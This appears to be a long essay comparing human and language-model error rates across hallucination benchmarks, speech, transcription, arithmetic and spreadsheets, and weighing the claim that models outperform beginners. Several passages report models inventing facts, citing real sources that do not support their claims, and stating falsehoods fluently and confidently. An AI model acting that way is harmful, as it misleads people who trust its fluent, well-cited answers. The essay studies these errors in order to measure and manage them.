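| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases or to Opus 4.5 on programming, where error rates with search were slightly higher.

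When models use search, most of the remaining failures are claims that cite a real source but are not supported by it. Fan and colleagues give separate rates for the two checks in the research field. The share of such claims there is the total failure rate minus the share of claims with a missing or misdescribed source.

| Research field | Source missing or misdescribed | Real source, unsupported claim |
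|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It halved the number of unsupported claims for Opus 4.5 but hardly changed it for GPT-5.2-thinking. Fan and colleagues suggest that unsupported claims remained partly because many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. The models could confirm that a paper existed without reading it. Readers are less likely to notice an unsupported claim about a real paper than an invented title, because the link works.

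An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, a model fails the check if it states a true fact about a drug but cites the wrong guideline for it. The 30% for Opus 4.5 with search is therefore the share of claims that its sources don't support, and the share that are false may be lower. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from the research field, it agreed with two human annotators' joint verdict on whether a claim was supported 88% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

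Error rates depend at least as much on the questions as on the model. On LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, models in the GPT-5 family make unsupported claims about 1% of the time without search. On HalluHard, GPT-5's average rate without search is 72%. Rare facts cause many of the errors, as one would expect from the singleton argument.

Fan and colleagues tested this with a separate set of 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but little-known ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the obscure ones. The researchers guess that the training text contains enough traces of an obscure item to prompt an answer, but too few for the model to get it right. The students with the word lists also made errors on words that felt familiar, but seldom on unrelated ones. This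 similarity suggests a shared cause, but neither study shows that there is one.

The HalluHard models were current at the start of 2026, and newer ones may do better. Developers publish their own error rates for newer models, but these figures can change. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% in one from later the same afternoon. The listed rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of how the available models perform. That may well be true, but the revision increased Astra's advantage over Sol from a factor of about 3 to nearly 5. The 2% also can't be compared with HalluHard's 30%, because the two rates come from different tests.

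### Comparing people and models on the same questions

A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions and the same aids, and let both decline to answer. The word-list tests can't be compared this way with any of the model tests, because students heard each list once and had to remember it, while a model given a list as text can still read it when it answers.

SimpleQA comes closest to a direct comparison of people and models. The third human trainer, who could look things up, got 94.4% of 1,000 questions right according to the automatic grader, or 95.9% after correcting the grader's 15 mistakes. GPT-5-thinking with search got 95.1% right on the test, so the two are about level.

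OpenAI had already removed the questions on which two trainers disagreed, which favours a third trainer in this comparison. It had also chosen questions that its earlier models got wrong, which works against models. The trainers check facts for a living, so they are not inexperienced at this task. The two scores count only right answers, so the remaining 4 or 5% could be false statements or abstentions.

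The SimpleQA figures for models without search can't be used to compare people with models, because the trainers worked from sources and the models from memory. The people in the HalluHard study graded claims but didn't write answers themselves. Two postgraduates needed about ten hours to check ten answers, which gives some idea of how much work a careful human benchmark on such questions would take.

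Someone with no professional training who answered "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience would get a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that did the same would have placed fourth among the 36 models tested at the launch in 2025, because all but three gave more wrong answers than right ones. By November 2026, the leading models scored far above 0. Real beginners might not abstain so consistently, since the students at Rice wrote down false words despite instructions not to guess.

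## Speech and arithmetic: error rates of people and models

Most adults have practised speaking and calculating for years, so their errors in these tasks rarely come from missing knowledge. Someone who says "par cark" knows the words "car park", and someone who gets a long multiplication wrong usually knows the times tables. Both tasks also consist of many small steps, so they are a better human comparison than recall when assessing the argument that errors compound.

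### Hesitations and slips of the tongue

Conversation is full of what linguists call disfluencies, such as "um", repeated words, and abandoned and restarted sentences. *To errr is human* (Shriberg, 2001) gives a rate of roughly 5 to 10 per 100 words for natural English conversation, and below 1 per 100 for restricted dialogues with a computer. A disfluency need not be an error, since a speaker may pause to choose a better word. Shriberg considers the cause of a given disfluency difficult or impossible to determine.

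A slip of the tongue is an unintended departure from what the speaker meant to say. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example "this spring has a seat in it". Experimenters can induce slips even in people who aren't speaking aloud, which indicates that slips originate in the mind rather than the mouth.

In *Slips of the tongue in the London-Lund corpus of spontaneous conversation* (1981), Garnham, Shillcock and colleagues searched transcripts of 34 conversations between educated British adults to estimate how common slips are. One researcher marked every possible slip in a text, then three or four of the researchers met to discuss whether each had another plausible explanation. They kept 191 slips.

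| Part of speech affected | Slips | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 55 | a stray "k" before "patient complains" |
| Parts of words | 25 | "oral contraception" for "oral contraceptives" |
| Whole words | 86 | "notch" for "niche" |
| Phrases | 20 | "listed up", from "enlisted" and "joined up" |
| Other | 5 | "confer a picture into your room" |

The conversations contain between 170,000 and 340,000 words, so the rate is about 0.6 to 1.1 slips per 1,000 words. Garnham and colleagues call their count conservative. They left out false starts and anything ambiguous, such as a "k" before "second" that could have been the start of "a couple of seconds". Even so, disfluencies are at least 45 times as common as the slips they counted, so counting every "um" as an error would greatly exaggerate how badly people speak.

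Speakers also correct some of their slips. One person in the recordings said "fruit pickers" and then "fruit growers I mean", while others carried on without correcting themselves. Garnham and colleagues did not count the corrections, so their figure includes corrected slips, and the rate of uncorrected slips must be lower.

### The matching measure for a model's text

The closest equivalent to a speaker's slip in a model's output is a grammatical mistake or a wrong word. Writing is a fairer comparison than speech, because writers and reasoning models can both revise before giving a final version. A reasoning model may make several false starts in its written reasoning and still give a clean final answer, and counting those false starts as errors would be like counting a speaker's "um" as an error.

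In *Thinking is Bad* (2008), Raymond Panko, a University of Hawaii professor who collects studies of human error, gives people's accuracy as 99.5% to 99.8% for mechanical actions, such as typing a word, and 95% to 98% for whole sentences. For documents he gives 0%, because any document of nontrivial length will contain a spelling or grammar mistake.

Chatbots regularly produce pages without a spelling mistake, and they almost certainly make fewer such mistakes than most people do in a first draft. This is an impression from ordinary use. For a proper comparison, the same editors would need to mark chatbots' and people's texts without knowing which ones chatbots wrote.

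### Transcribing the same recordings

Speech recognition allows a more direct comparison because people and machines can transcribe the same recording. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript.

In 2016, Microsoft researchers claimed that their speech recognition system had reached human parity on Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations. The word error rate was 5.9% for professional transcribers and 5.8% for the system. IBM researchers disputed the human figure the following year. Their own transcribers, working with more checks, had an error rate of 5.1%, against 5.5% for IBM's system. On a second collection, of calls between friends and relatives, the human error rate was 11.3% in Microsoft's study and 6.8% in IBM's. The result of the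 comparison therefore depended largely on how carefully the people worked.

People also write the reference transcript. Language Log, a linguistics blog, reports that transcribers tend to leave out disfluencies, partly because listeners forget them and partly because the text reads better without them. Suppose a speaker says 100 words, 6 of which are "um" or "uh", and the reference omits those 6. A system that writes down exactly what the speaker said then has 6 insertions against 94 reference words, an error rate of 6.4%, unless the scoring rules make fillers optional. That is higher than the error rate that Microsoft and IBM disagreed about.

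These parity claims are about ten years old and concern particular sets of telephone calls. They do not give an error rate for current systems or for a noisy room with several people talking at once.

### Why fluent wording is weak evidence of truth

A low rate of slips indicates that a speaker or a model is good at forming sentences, but it doesn't measure whether those sentences are true. The speaker who said "notch" instead of "niche" may have been right about the facts.

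A model can write a fluent sentence that is false. Suppose it states an obscure person's birthday in eight tokens, with the whole date counted as one token for simplicity. Grammar and common usage determine the other seven, and the model gets each of these right 99% of the time. If it has no information about the date, it picks one of 365 at random. The sentence is then fluent about 93% of the time but true only about 0.3% of the time. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Kalai were equally well written.

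People also make confident errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) repeats a problem from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, and they feel as sure of this as they would of an easy subtraction. The ball costs five cents. If it cost ten, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

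Listeners may reasonably take a friend's hesitation as a sign of doubt, but a chatbot largely lacks this signal unless training has taught it to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

### Human error rates in calculation and spreadsheets

According to Panko, researchers in different fields found in the 1980s that people make errors at similar rates when tasks are about equally complex. He says people usually make 1 to 5 errors per 100 simple but nontrivial actions, such as calculating, writing or entering a line of program code. He lists four large collections of industrial code inspections and a group of laboratory studies on spreadsheets.

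| Evidence | Error rate |
|---|---|
| More than 6,000 industrial code inspections | 1.9% of lines |
| National Software Quality Experiment | 2.0% of lines |
| 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems | 3.2% of lines |
| AT&T, 2.5 million lines of code | 3.7% of lines |
| 14 laboratory studies of spreadsheets, 967 people | 3.9% of cells |

The spreadsheet figure is especially relevant to models with calculators, because people still got 3.9% of cells wrong even though the software did all the arithmetic. In one experiment that Panko describes, 45% of the errors were in logic, such as using the wrong formula, 31% were omissions, and 23% were mechanical, such as typing errors or pointing to the wrong cell.

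If 3.9% of cells are wrong and the errors are independent, a result that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance of including at least one error, and one that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance. Intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets in actual use found errors in 94% of them, which agrees only roughly with the calculation. The inspectors will have missed some errors, and most of the inspections were commercial audits, which organisations may order for unusually large or already suspect spreadsheets.

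Experience reduces errors less than one might expect. Panko reproduces figures from Swain and Guttman's 1983 handbook of human reliability that compare workers with less than six months' practice at a task to workers with more. The handbook gives both groups the same error rate for step-by-step tasks under ideal conditions, but gives the newer workers twice the rate for tasks that require diagnosis and decisions, or under moderately high stress. Other studies Panko cites also found a ratio of about two to one.

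But these newer workers had jobs and presumably some instruction, so the ratio doesn't apply to someone who has never learned the task. A person who has forgotten how to do long multiplication would almost certainly make more than twice as many errors as an accountant.

### A figure of 1.5% for five-digit multiplication

Online discussions of language models cite a human error rate of about 1.5% for five-digit multiplication and credit it to Panko's website. They usually omit the original study, who was tested and what aids those people had. Without these details the figure can't serve as a human benchmark, because aids greatly affect the error rate.

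We can calculate how accurate someone using pencil and paper would have to be to match this figure. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 single-digit products and 20 additions, or 45 steps. This is an undercount because it leaves out some of the carrying. The table below gives the chance of a right answer if every step has the same independent chance of error and nobody corrects mistakes. Its middle column is for a four-digit number times a three-digit number, which takes 27 steps.

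| Error rate per step | Right answer after 27 steps | Right answer after 45 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| 0.5% | 87.3% | 79.8% |
| 1% | 76.2% | 63.6% |
| 5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |

A person who got only 1.5% of the products wrong would have to make an error in only about one step in 3,000, far fewer than Panko's figure for typing of one error in every 200 to 500 actions. An error rate of 1.5% is therefore hard to believe for unchecked work on paper, but more plausible for people who checked their answers or used a calculator. Entering two five-digit numbers, a multiplication sign and an equals sign on a calculator takes 12 keystrokes. At Panko's typing rates, 2.4% to 5.8% of attempts would contain a wrong key, and people would notice some of those errors.

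*I can't multiply 2573 by 389* (Math with Bad Drawings, 2022) recounts an anecdote in which four members of a mathematics department tried that product by hand and all got it wrong. They counted 12 multiplications and 15 additions, many done while holding a carried number in memory. A colleague called the result pitiful, and the blogger replied that with enough digits everyone would make a mistake.

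Four failures out of four would be surprising for careful people. At an error rate of 1% per step, each person would succeed 76% of the time, and all four would fail only about 0.3% of the time. Even at 2% per step, all four would fail only about 3% of the time. Perhaps these four were out of practice or in a hurry. People also write about this sort of result because it is unusual, so it isn't representative of how well mathematicians multiply.

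### Why a model finds long multiplication hard in one pass

The same product shows why a model struggles when it has to write the answer immediately. The usual method works from the last digit to the left, and each column adds its single-digit products to the carry from the column before.

| Column | Sum | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3×9 = 27 | 7 | 2 |
| Tens | 7×9 + 3×8 + 2 = 89 | 9 | 8 |
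| Hundreds | 5×9 + 7×8 + 3×3 + 8 = 118 | 8 | 11 |
| Thousands | 2×9 + 5×8 + 7×3 + 11 = 90 | 0 | 9 |
| Ten thousands | 2×8 + 5×3 + 9 = 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Hundred thousands | 2×3 + 4 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Millions | 1 | 1 | none |

The product of 2573 and 389 is 1,000,897. Its last digit depends only on 3 × 9, but its first digit depends on a carry that has passed through all six other columns. Changing 2573 to 2570 makes the product 999,730, which has a different first digit and is one digit shorter.

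A model that answers at once has to write that first digit first, so it must already have worked out the whole chain of carries, or reached the same result another way, inside the network. In practice a token may hold several digits, but the difficulty remains. A Transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can't take more sequential steps per token for a longer number.

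Results in circuit theory show that a network with a fixed number of layers can still multiply long numbers if the layers are wide enough. It is harder for a model to learn such a method from examples that contain only questions and finished answers, because they leave out the carries. A model can use easy patterns to get the size of the answer and its last digit right while still getting the middle digits wrong.

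Early results fit this account. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 multiplication problems without worked examples. It got 59% right when multiplying two three-digit numbers, and almost none right with two five-digit numbers. They also trained GPT-3 on many multiplication problems. It then did well on numbers of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones, which suggests that it had not learned the general method. Both models are several generations old, so these figures don't describe current models.

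### What written working changes

A model that writes out its working can follow the table from top to bottom. For each line it needs the two original numbers and the last carry, which are already in the text. The model uses this text as a person uses paper, and it runs through all its layers again for every token of working. At the end it only has to copy the digits in reverse order. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task became easy for a similar reason when the model wrote the route backwards.

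Writing out the working replaces a single hard step with dozens of easy ones, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong. It therefore helps only when the easy steps are very reliable, or when the model detects its mistakes.

By early 2025 there were reports that OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, could multiply nine-digit numbers exactly. These reports suggest that the 2023 results went out of date quickly, but knowing that a model can do something doesn't tell us its error rate. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers digit by digit takes 81 single-digit products and about 144 additions, counting the carries in each row and the sums of the columns. To get 95% of such problems right, a model that works this way and never corrects itself can err in only about 0.02% of steps, roughly a ninth of the lowest error rate that Panko gives for typing. A model that groups digits or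 corrects itself can get the same share right with less accurate steps.

Such a model would calculate by hand more reliably than almost any person, with the same kind of training objective and the same one-token-at-a-time output as GPT-4. The main change was the practice in long written reasoning that post-training gives. The early failures at multiplication were poor evidence of a permanent limit on next-token predictors.

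### What a calculator changes

A model with a calculator or a programming tool doesn't have to multiply. It writes the expression, a program evaluates it, and the model copies the result into its answer. The number of digits then hardly matters, except that the model may miscopy a long number.

The errors that remain when a model uses a calculator are like those people make when they build spreadsheets. The model may use last year's figure instead of this year's, add where it should subtract, or leave out a cost, and the result will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. In one of Panko's experiments, people had to price walls built by crews of two working three eight-hour days, and most of the errors came from leaving out the number of workers, days or hours.

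So an error rate for multiplication alone, whether 1.5% or 0%, is a poor predictor of how often a person or a model will get a business calculation right. A comparison on word problems should let both people and models use a calculator and count wrong final answers, including those caused by misreading the question.

### What checking adds

A person who multiplies five-digit numbers with an error rate of 0.1% per step would get 4.4% of the answers wrong, by the calculation above. Checking lowers this rate by an amount that depends on the kind of check.

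People miss many errors when they check finished work. Panko reports that in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people who inspected spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average. In one of the studies he cites, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught even the simplest errors, and none found all 14. Figures for software are less settled. Panko put the share of errors that one inspector finds at 40% to 60% in 2008 and at 20% to 40% in 2016. If rereading catches 60% of the errors in a multiplication, 1.8% of the answers are still wrong.

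Routine checks during a task can find errors that a person doesn't suspect. Panko describes a 1984 study in which Carl Martin Allwood observed students solving mathematical problems. The students sometimes looked for an error because something seemed wrong, sometimes because they had a particular mistake in mind, and sometimes purely as a precaution. The precautionary checks often found mistakes that the other two kinds had missed.

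Redoing the whole calculation and comparing the answers works even better than rereading, provided the two attempts are independent. Both would then be wrong only 0.2% of the time, and they would rarely give the same wrong number. But someone who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will make the same mistake twice. If fixed misunderstandings like this cause half of the person's wrong answers, 2.2% of all answers will be wrong and still pass the comparison, which is a higher error rate than rereading leaves.

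Models have the same problem. A model can sample a second answer in seconds, without getting tired or bored. This exposes errors that the model makes only some of the time, but not errors it makes every time.

Checking with a different method catches some errors that repeating the calculation would miss. Casting out nines, an old check for multiplication, repeatedly replaces each number with the sum of its digits until one digit is left. For 2573 this gives 8, and for 389 it gives 2. Their product, 16, reduces to 7, and so does 1,000,897, so the answer passes. About one random wrong answer in nine would still pass, which would cut the 4.4% to about 0.5%. The method never catches two swapped digits, since swapping them leaves their sum unchanged.

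## The argument that models already beat inexperienced people

Offices let interns, trainees and new staff do real work even though beginners make mistakes. Some defenders of language models reason that anyone who relies on a beginner should be willing to rely on a model that makes fewer mistakes. Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Inexperienced people get a share h of cases wrong on some task.
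2. A language model gets a smaller share wrong on the same task.
3. We rely on inexperienced people to do that task.
4. The error rate is what should decide whether to rely on someone or something.
5. So we should rely on the model to do it.

Suppose trainees at an accounting firm enter 8 of every 100 invoices incorrectly and a model enters 5 incorrectly. Premises 1 and 2 are then true, and if 3 and 4 are also true, the firm should give the invoices to the model. The argument doesn't require a model to be free of errors, so the proofs that every model makes some errors don't refute it. It applies to one task at a time, because a model that does better than trainees at entering invoices may do worse than they do at handling complaints.

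### Amodei's remark and Mollick's test

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a press briefing that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", according to a TechCrunch report reprinted as Business Ghana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*. He said that he suspected this was true, but that it depends on how one measures it. He was arguing that hallucinations would not stop Anthropic from reaching human-level AI. He said that broadcasters, politicians and people in all kinds of jobs make mistakes all the time, but acknowledged that models' confidence in presenting falsehoods might be a problem.

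The remark compares models with people in general, not with beginners, and doesn't specify a task. TechCrunch found the claim difficult to verify because most hallucination tests compare models with each other. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 did better than people on structured factual quizzes in internal tests. But the article doesn't include the questions, scores or any details about the participants, and TechCrunch's report doesn't mention any such tests, so this account adds little support.

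In *Who believes more myths about humans*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, gave ChatGPT 48 popular myths about psychology, such as the idea that dreams have symbolic meaning, and compared its answers with those of psychology students in a separate published study. Introductory students got 41% right, final-year students 50%, and ChatGPT 85%. Mollick had expected ChatGPT to do badly because its training text would contain many of the myths.

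The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. Every statement on the list was a myth, so someone who marked them all false would have scored 100%. The myths were also ones many people believe, which raises human error rates, just as OpenAI's choice of questions for SimpleQA raised models' error rates.

Mollick's second list had 23 statements about the brain and learning, some true and some myths, so ChatGPT could not have done well by rejecting everything. It got 87% right, compared with 68% for instructional designers, 65% for college instructors and 60% for university administrators. On a third list, of 28 statements about teaching methods, the three groups got 80% to 83% right. ChatGPT got all 28 right, or 27 if its qualified answer about rereading counts as wrong. These groups work in education, so ChatGPT did better than people with relevant experience on these questions,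 not just beginners.

Amodei and Mollick both support the premise that models make fewer errors, but neither defends the whole argument. Mollick wrote that his results did not mean people should trust ChatGPT. He thought the results suggested that experts working with AI might make fewer errors.

### Laypeople with a model's answer in front of them

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested people closer to the beginners in the argument. They recruited American adults online and gave 200 of them 40 multiple-choice questions each, on subjects from high-school to professional level. Judging by the pay, participants had about a minute per question. They saw an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 (an older Google model), estimated the chance that the answer was right, and then gave their own.

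Participants who saw GPT-3.5's answers got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model alone. With PaLM 2, the figures were 45% and 47%. Participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's original answer had been right 39% of the time.

These figures imply that the models were right about 52% of the time when participants kept the answer. Participants therefore had some idea which answers to doubt, but usually didn't know enough to replace them with better ones.

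The experiment doesn't measure how well participants would have done alone, because they saw the model's answer first. Steyvers and colleagues cite an earlier study in which online workers without specialised knowledge got 35% right on similar questions, where guessing gets 25%. They also deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models would probably have scored higher on the full test. So even GPT-3.5 very likely made fewer errors than an untrained person on exam questions outside that person's field.

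All the models in these comparisons date from before 2025. Models have since become much better at factual questions, so a current one would probably beat the same people by more. But answering exam questions is different from the work beginners do in most jobs, such as reviewing contracts, taking a patient's history or fixing a fault in a program. At work, a trainee can open the file, ask a colleague and spend an afternoon on the problem. A fair comparison on such work would give the trainee and the model the same documents and tools, record how long each took, and count abstentions separately from errors.

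### Twenty attempts at one statistical task

A model that makes fewer errors than experts presumably makes fewer than beginners too, so comparisons with experts can support the argument. They can't easily refute it, because a model that makes more errors than experts may still make fewer than beginners.

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with experts on a task where the size of each error could be measured. The task came from a 2016 competition in which teams of statisticians with doctorates each wrote one program to analyse 7,700 datasets without seeing them. The program had to estimate how much a treatment had changed an outcome when the treatment was not randomly assigned. The organisers had simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex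 5.2, OpenAI's most advanced model for such work at the time, and collected 20 separate programs.

| Result | Programs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 3 |
| Ran, with extreme errors | 5 |
| Ran, but did notably worse than the experts | 4 |
| Ran, with errors similar in size to those of mid-ranking experts | 8 |

The researchers measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome, a measure of how much it normally varies. By a common convention, a treatment effect of 0.8 standard deviations is large. The five extreme programs had typical errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion standard deviations. The typical errors of the nine expert entries differed from each other by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

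A count of failures would put the program with an error of 3 in the same group as the one with an error of 219 billion, but the smaller error could do more harm. Anyone who saw an estimate in the billions would know that something was wrong, and the three programs that didn't run produced no estimates. The program with a typical error of 3 had an average error of −2.8, so its estimates were too low on most of the datasets, and someone without statistical training might have accepted them.

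Perrett and colleagues conclude that the model's performance is not equivalent to experts', and their data support this for the task they chose. The difference in variability is harder to interpret, because the experts' entries were finished work by different teams, who had probably tested their programs and discarded bad versions, while the model's programs were 20 separate attempts with no selection among them. A team's untested first drafts would also have produced more variable results.

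No beginners took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have beaten them. The closest substitutes are six entries that used naive or outdated methods. Their errors varied little compared with the model's, which suggests that a beginner who applied a simple standard method might have been mediocre but not wrong by billions. A beginner who tried to write an advanced method from scratch could have failed as badly as the model.

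The results also show that a high success rate can hide large errors. Perrett and colleagues cite OpenAI's GDPval, which compares models' work with that of professionals. ChatGPT 5.2 did at least as well as the professionals 74.9% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how bad its work was the rest of the time.

### What relying on a beginner involves

When we rely on inexperienced people, someone usually checks their work. A partner reviews a new lawyer's draft, and a student nurse works beside a qualified nurse. The firm or hospital relies on the beginner's work together with the supervisor's check, which is reliability in sense 4.

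A model can make fewer errors than a trainee but leave more uncorrected if a supervisor checks only the trainee's work. Suppose a trainee gets 10% of cases wrong and a supervisor catches four in five of those errors, so 2% of all cases are still wrong. If a model gets 6% of cases wrong and nobody checks its work, three times as many errors remain.

Employers also arrange jobs around the mistakes they expect people to make. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives the example of casinos, which rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb before an operation so that the surgeon operates on the correct one, and they count the instruments afterwards. Copyediting and double-entry bookkeeping also exist to catch human errors. Many of these routines developed over a long time in response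 to human errors, and they may work less well on a model's errors.

Beginners also learn. Employers tolerate a new bookkeeper's errors partly because they expect fewer the next year, and because they will need experienced bookkeepers later. Correcting a model in one conversation usually doesn't change how it behaves in the next, unless the software stores the correction or someone adds it to the instructions. If models take over all the beginners' work, a firm may also have nobody to promote. Mollick, quoted in Willison (2024), said that using AI to skip necessary struggles can harm learning, and that AI is often most useful to people expert enough to spot its mistakes.

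But people can supervise models too. If the same supervisor catches four in five of the model's errors, its error rate falls from 6% to 1.2%, below the trainee's 2%. Mollick recommends something like this. Penn Today's *A Wharton professor says AI is like an ‘intern’* reports his view that AI is useful for a wide variety of tasks but needs a person's help. Some checks are easier with a model than with a person. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers, a repetition few people would tolerate.

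A firm can also correct every copy of a model at once by changing its instructions. But every copy shares any misunderstanding until someone notices it, whereas a trainee's misunderstanding affects only that trainee's files.

The reply is good, but the supervisor may catch a smaller share of the model's errors than of the trainee's. If the supervisor recognises only half of the model's errors, because they look unlike a trainee's or the text around them is so fluent, then 3% of cases remain wrong and the trainee is again the better choice. In this example, the model is the better choice only if the supervisor catches more than two-thirds of its errors. Whether supervisors do so has to be measured for each kind of work.

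In the statistical competition, all eight of the model's better programs used a published package for a method called causal forests, so the model didn't need to write the difficult part itself. Its extreme errors came from programs in which it wrote a different method from scratch. A supervisor who told the model to use the package might have prevented most of the failures. But Perrett and colleagues argue that improving the instructions takes expertise in statistics and programming, so the result would partly reflect the supervisor's skill. A firm that replaces its trainees with a model therefore still needs the trainees' supervisors to instruct it.

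The objection about supervision has much less force when the alternative to a model is an unsupervised person rather than a supervised trainee. Someone at home with a question about a tenancy agreement, for example, may otherwise ask a friend or guess.

### Equal error rates and unequal losses

The premise that the error rate should decide between a model and an inexperienced person is true only if all errors are about equally harmful. Otherwise the choice should depend on the expected loss, which is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by the harm it does, summed over all kinds.

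Legal aid offices are a realistic example because they must decide which applicants qualify for help. *Getting in the Door* (2024) tested language models on this task and counted 135 errors: 83 unnecessary follow-up questions, 49 wrong acceptances and 3 wrong denials. Suppose a staff member also made 135 errors, but with 3 unnecessary questions, 49 wrong acceptances and 83 wrong denials, and that both had handled 1,000 applicants. The staff member, the 1,000 applicants and the costs below are invented.

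| Kind of error | Cost of each | Models | Member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless question | $1 | 83 | 3 |
| Wrong acceptance | $10 | 49 | 49 |
| Wrong denial | $100 | 3 | 83 |
| All errors | | 135 | 135 |
| Error rate | | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Total loss | | $873 | $8,793 |
| Expected loss per applicant | | $0.87 | $8.79 |

The error rates are equal, but the member of staff's errors cost ten times as much. With this mix of errors, the member of staff would need an error rate of about 1.3% to match the models' expected loss. Taking costs into account therefore strengthens the case for the models in this example, though it could weaken it on another task.

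The ranking also depends on whose harm is counted. Needless questions and wrong acceptances burden the office, but a wrong denial mainly harms the applicant. An office that counted only its own staff time might prefer the staff member in the table.

The harm an error does also depends on whether anyone notices it in time. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) distinguishes loud errors, which crash a simulation, from silent ones, which produce a plausible but wrong result. In a task about lithium ions, all five runs with the basic set-up contained silent errors. In a task about depositing copper, the runs with stronger models had two loud errors and no silent ones. The system can try again after a crash, but the harm from a silent error depends on what people do with the wrong result.

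Suppose a loud error costs $5, to rerun the job, and a silent error costs $500. One silent error in 100 jobs then costs as much as a loud error in every job. A beginner getting stuck and asking for help counts as a loud error, and so does a model abstaining.

### Whether models' errors cluster

Errors are easier to manage if people know where to expect them. Suppose two workers each do 1,000 jobs, 100 each of ten kinds, and each makes 40 errors. The first makes all 40 on the same kind of job, so the employer can give those 100 jobs to someone else and accept the remaining 900 unchecked. The second makes four errors on each kind, so the employer has to check all 1,000 jobs to find them.

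Schneier and Sanders think people are like the first worker and language models are like the second. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, so someone who makes one calculus mistake is likely to make others, and is also likely to answer "I don't know" to other calculus questions. Tiredness and distraction affect human mistakes in predictable ways. Schneier and Sanders write that a model's errors come at seemingly random times without clustering around topics, and that the model is just as confident when it is wrong. In their example, a model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong.

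Their article is an essay with no measurements, and other evidence contradicts the claim that models' errors are spread evenly. ChatGPT accepted seven psychology myths, and at least 69% of final-year students also got each of them wrong. The tests of recall showed that models invent facts more often on obscure topics than on well-known ones. Schneier and Sanders concede some similarities between models and people, such as answering questions about more exotic places with familiar place names.

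The claim about confidence also needs qualifying, because the models had some information about when they were likely to be wrong, although their wording mostly didn't convey it. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues calculated the models' confidence from the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers. When a right answer and a wrong one were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

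A weaker version of Schneier and Sanders's view is more plausible: models' errors do cluster, but often in places where people don't expect them.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether models make errors where people expect them. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They worded each kind of task in 15 ways and rated every question using people's estimates of how likely an average person would be to fail it.

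Models got more questions wrong as the questions became harder for people. But they also failed on easy questions, and there was almost no level of difficulty at which errors were improbable. The exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was mostly on medium and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail on "Add 3913 and 92", then get it right when the user types "3913 + 92 =".

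A user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers will trust it to add 3913 and 92. This inference is usually safe with people, since someone who can do long sums can nearly always do short ones. When the inference fails for a model, the user has no reason to check the wrong answer.

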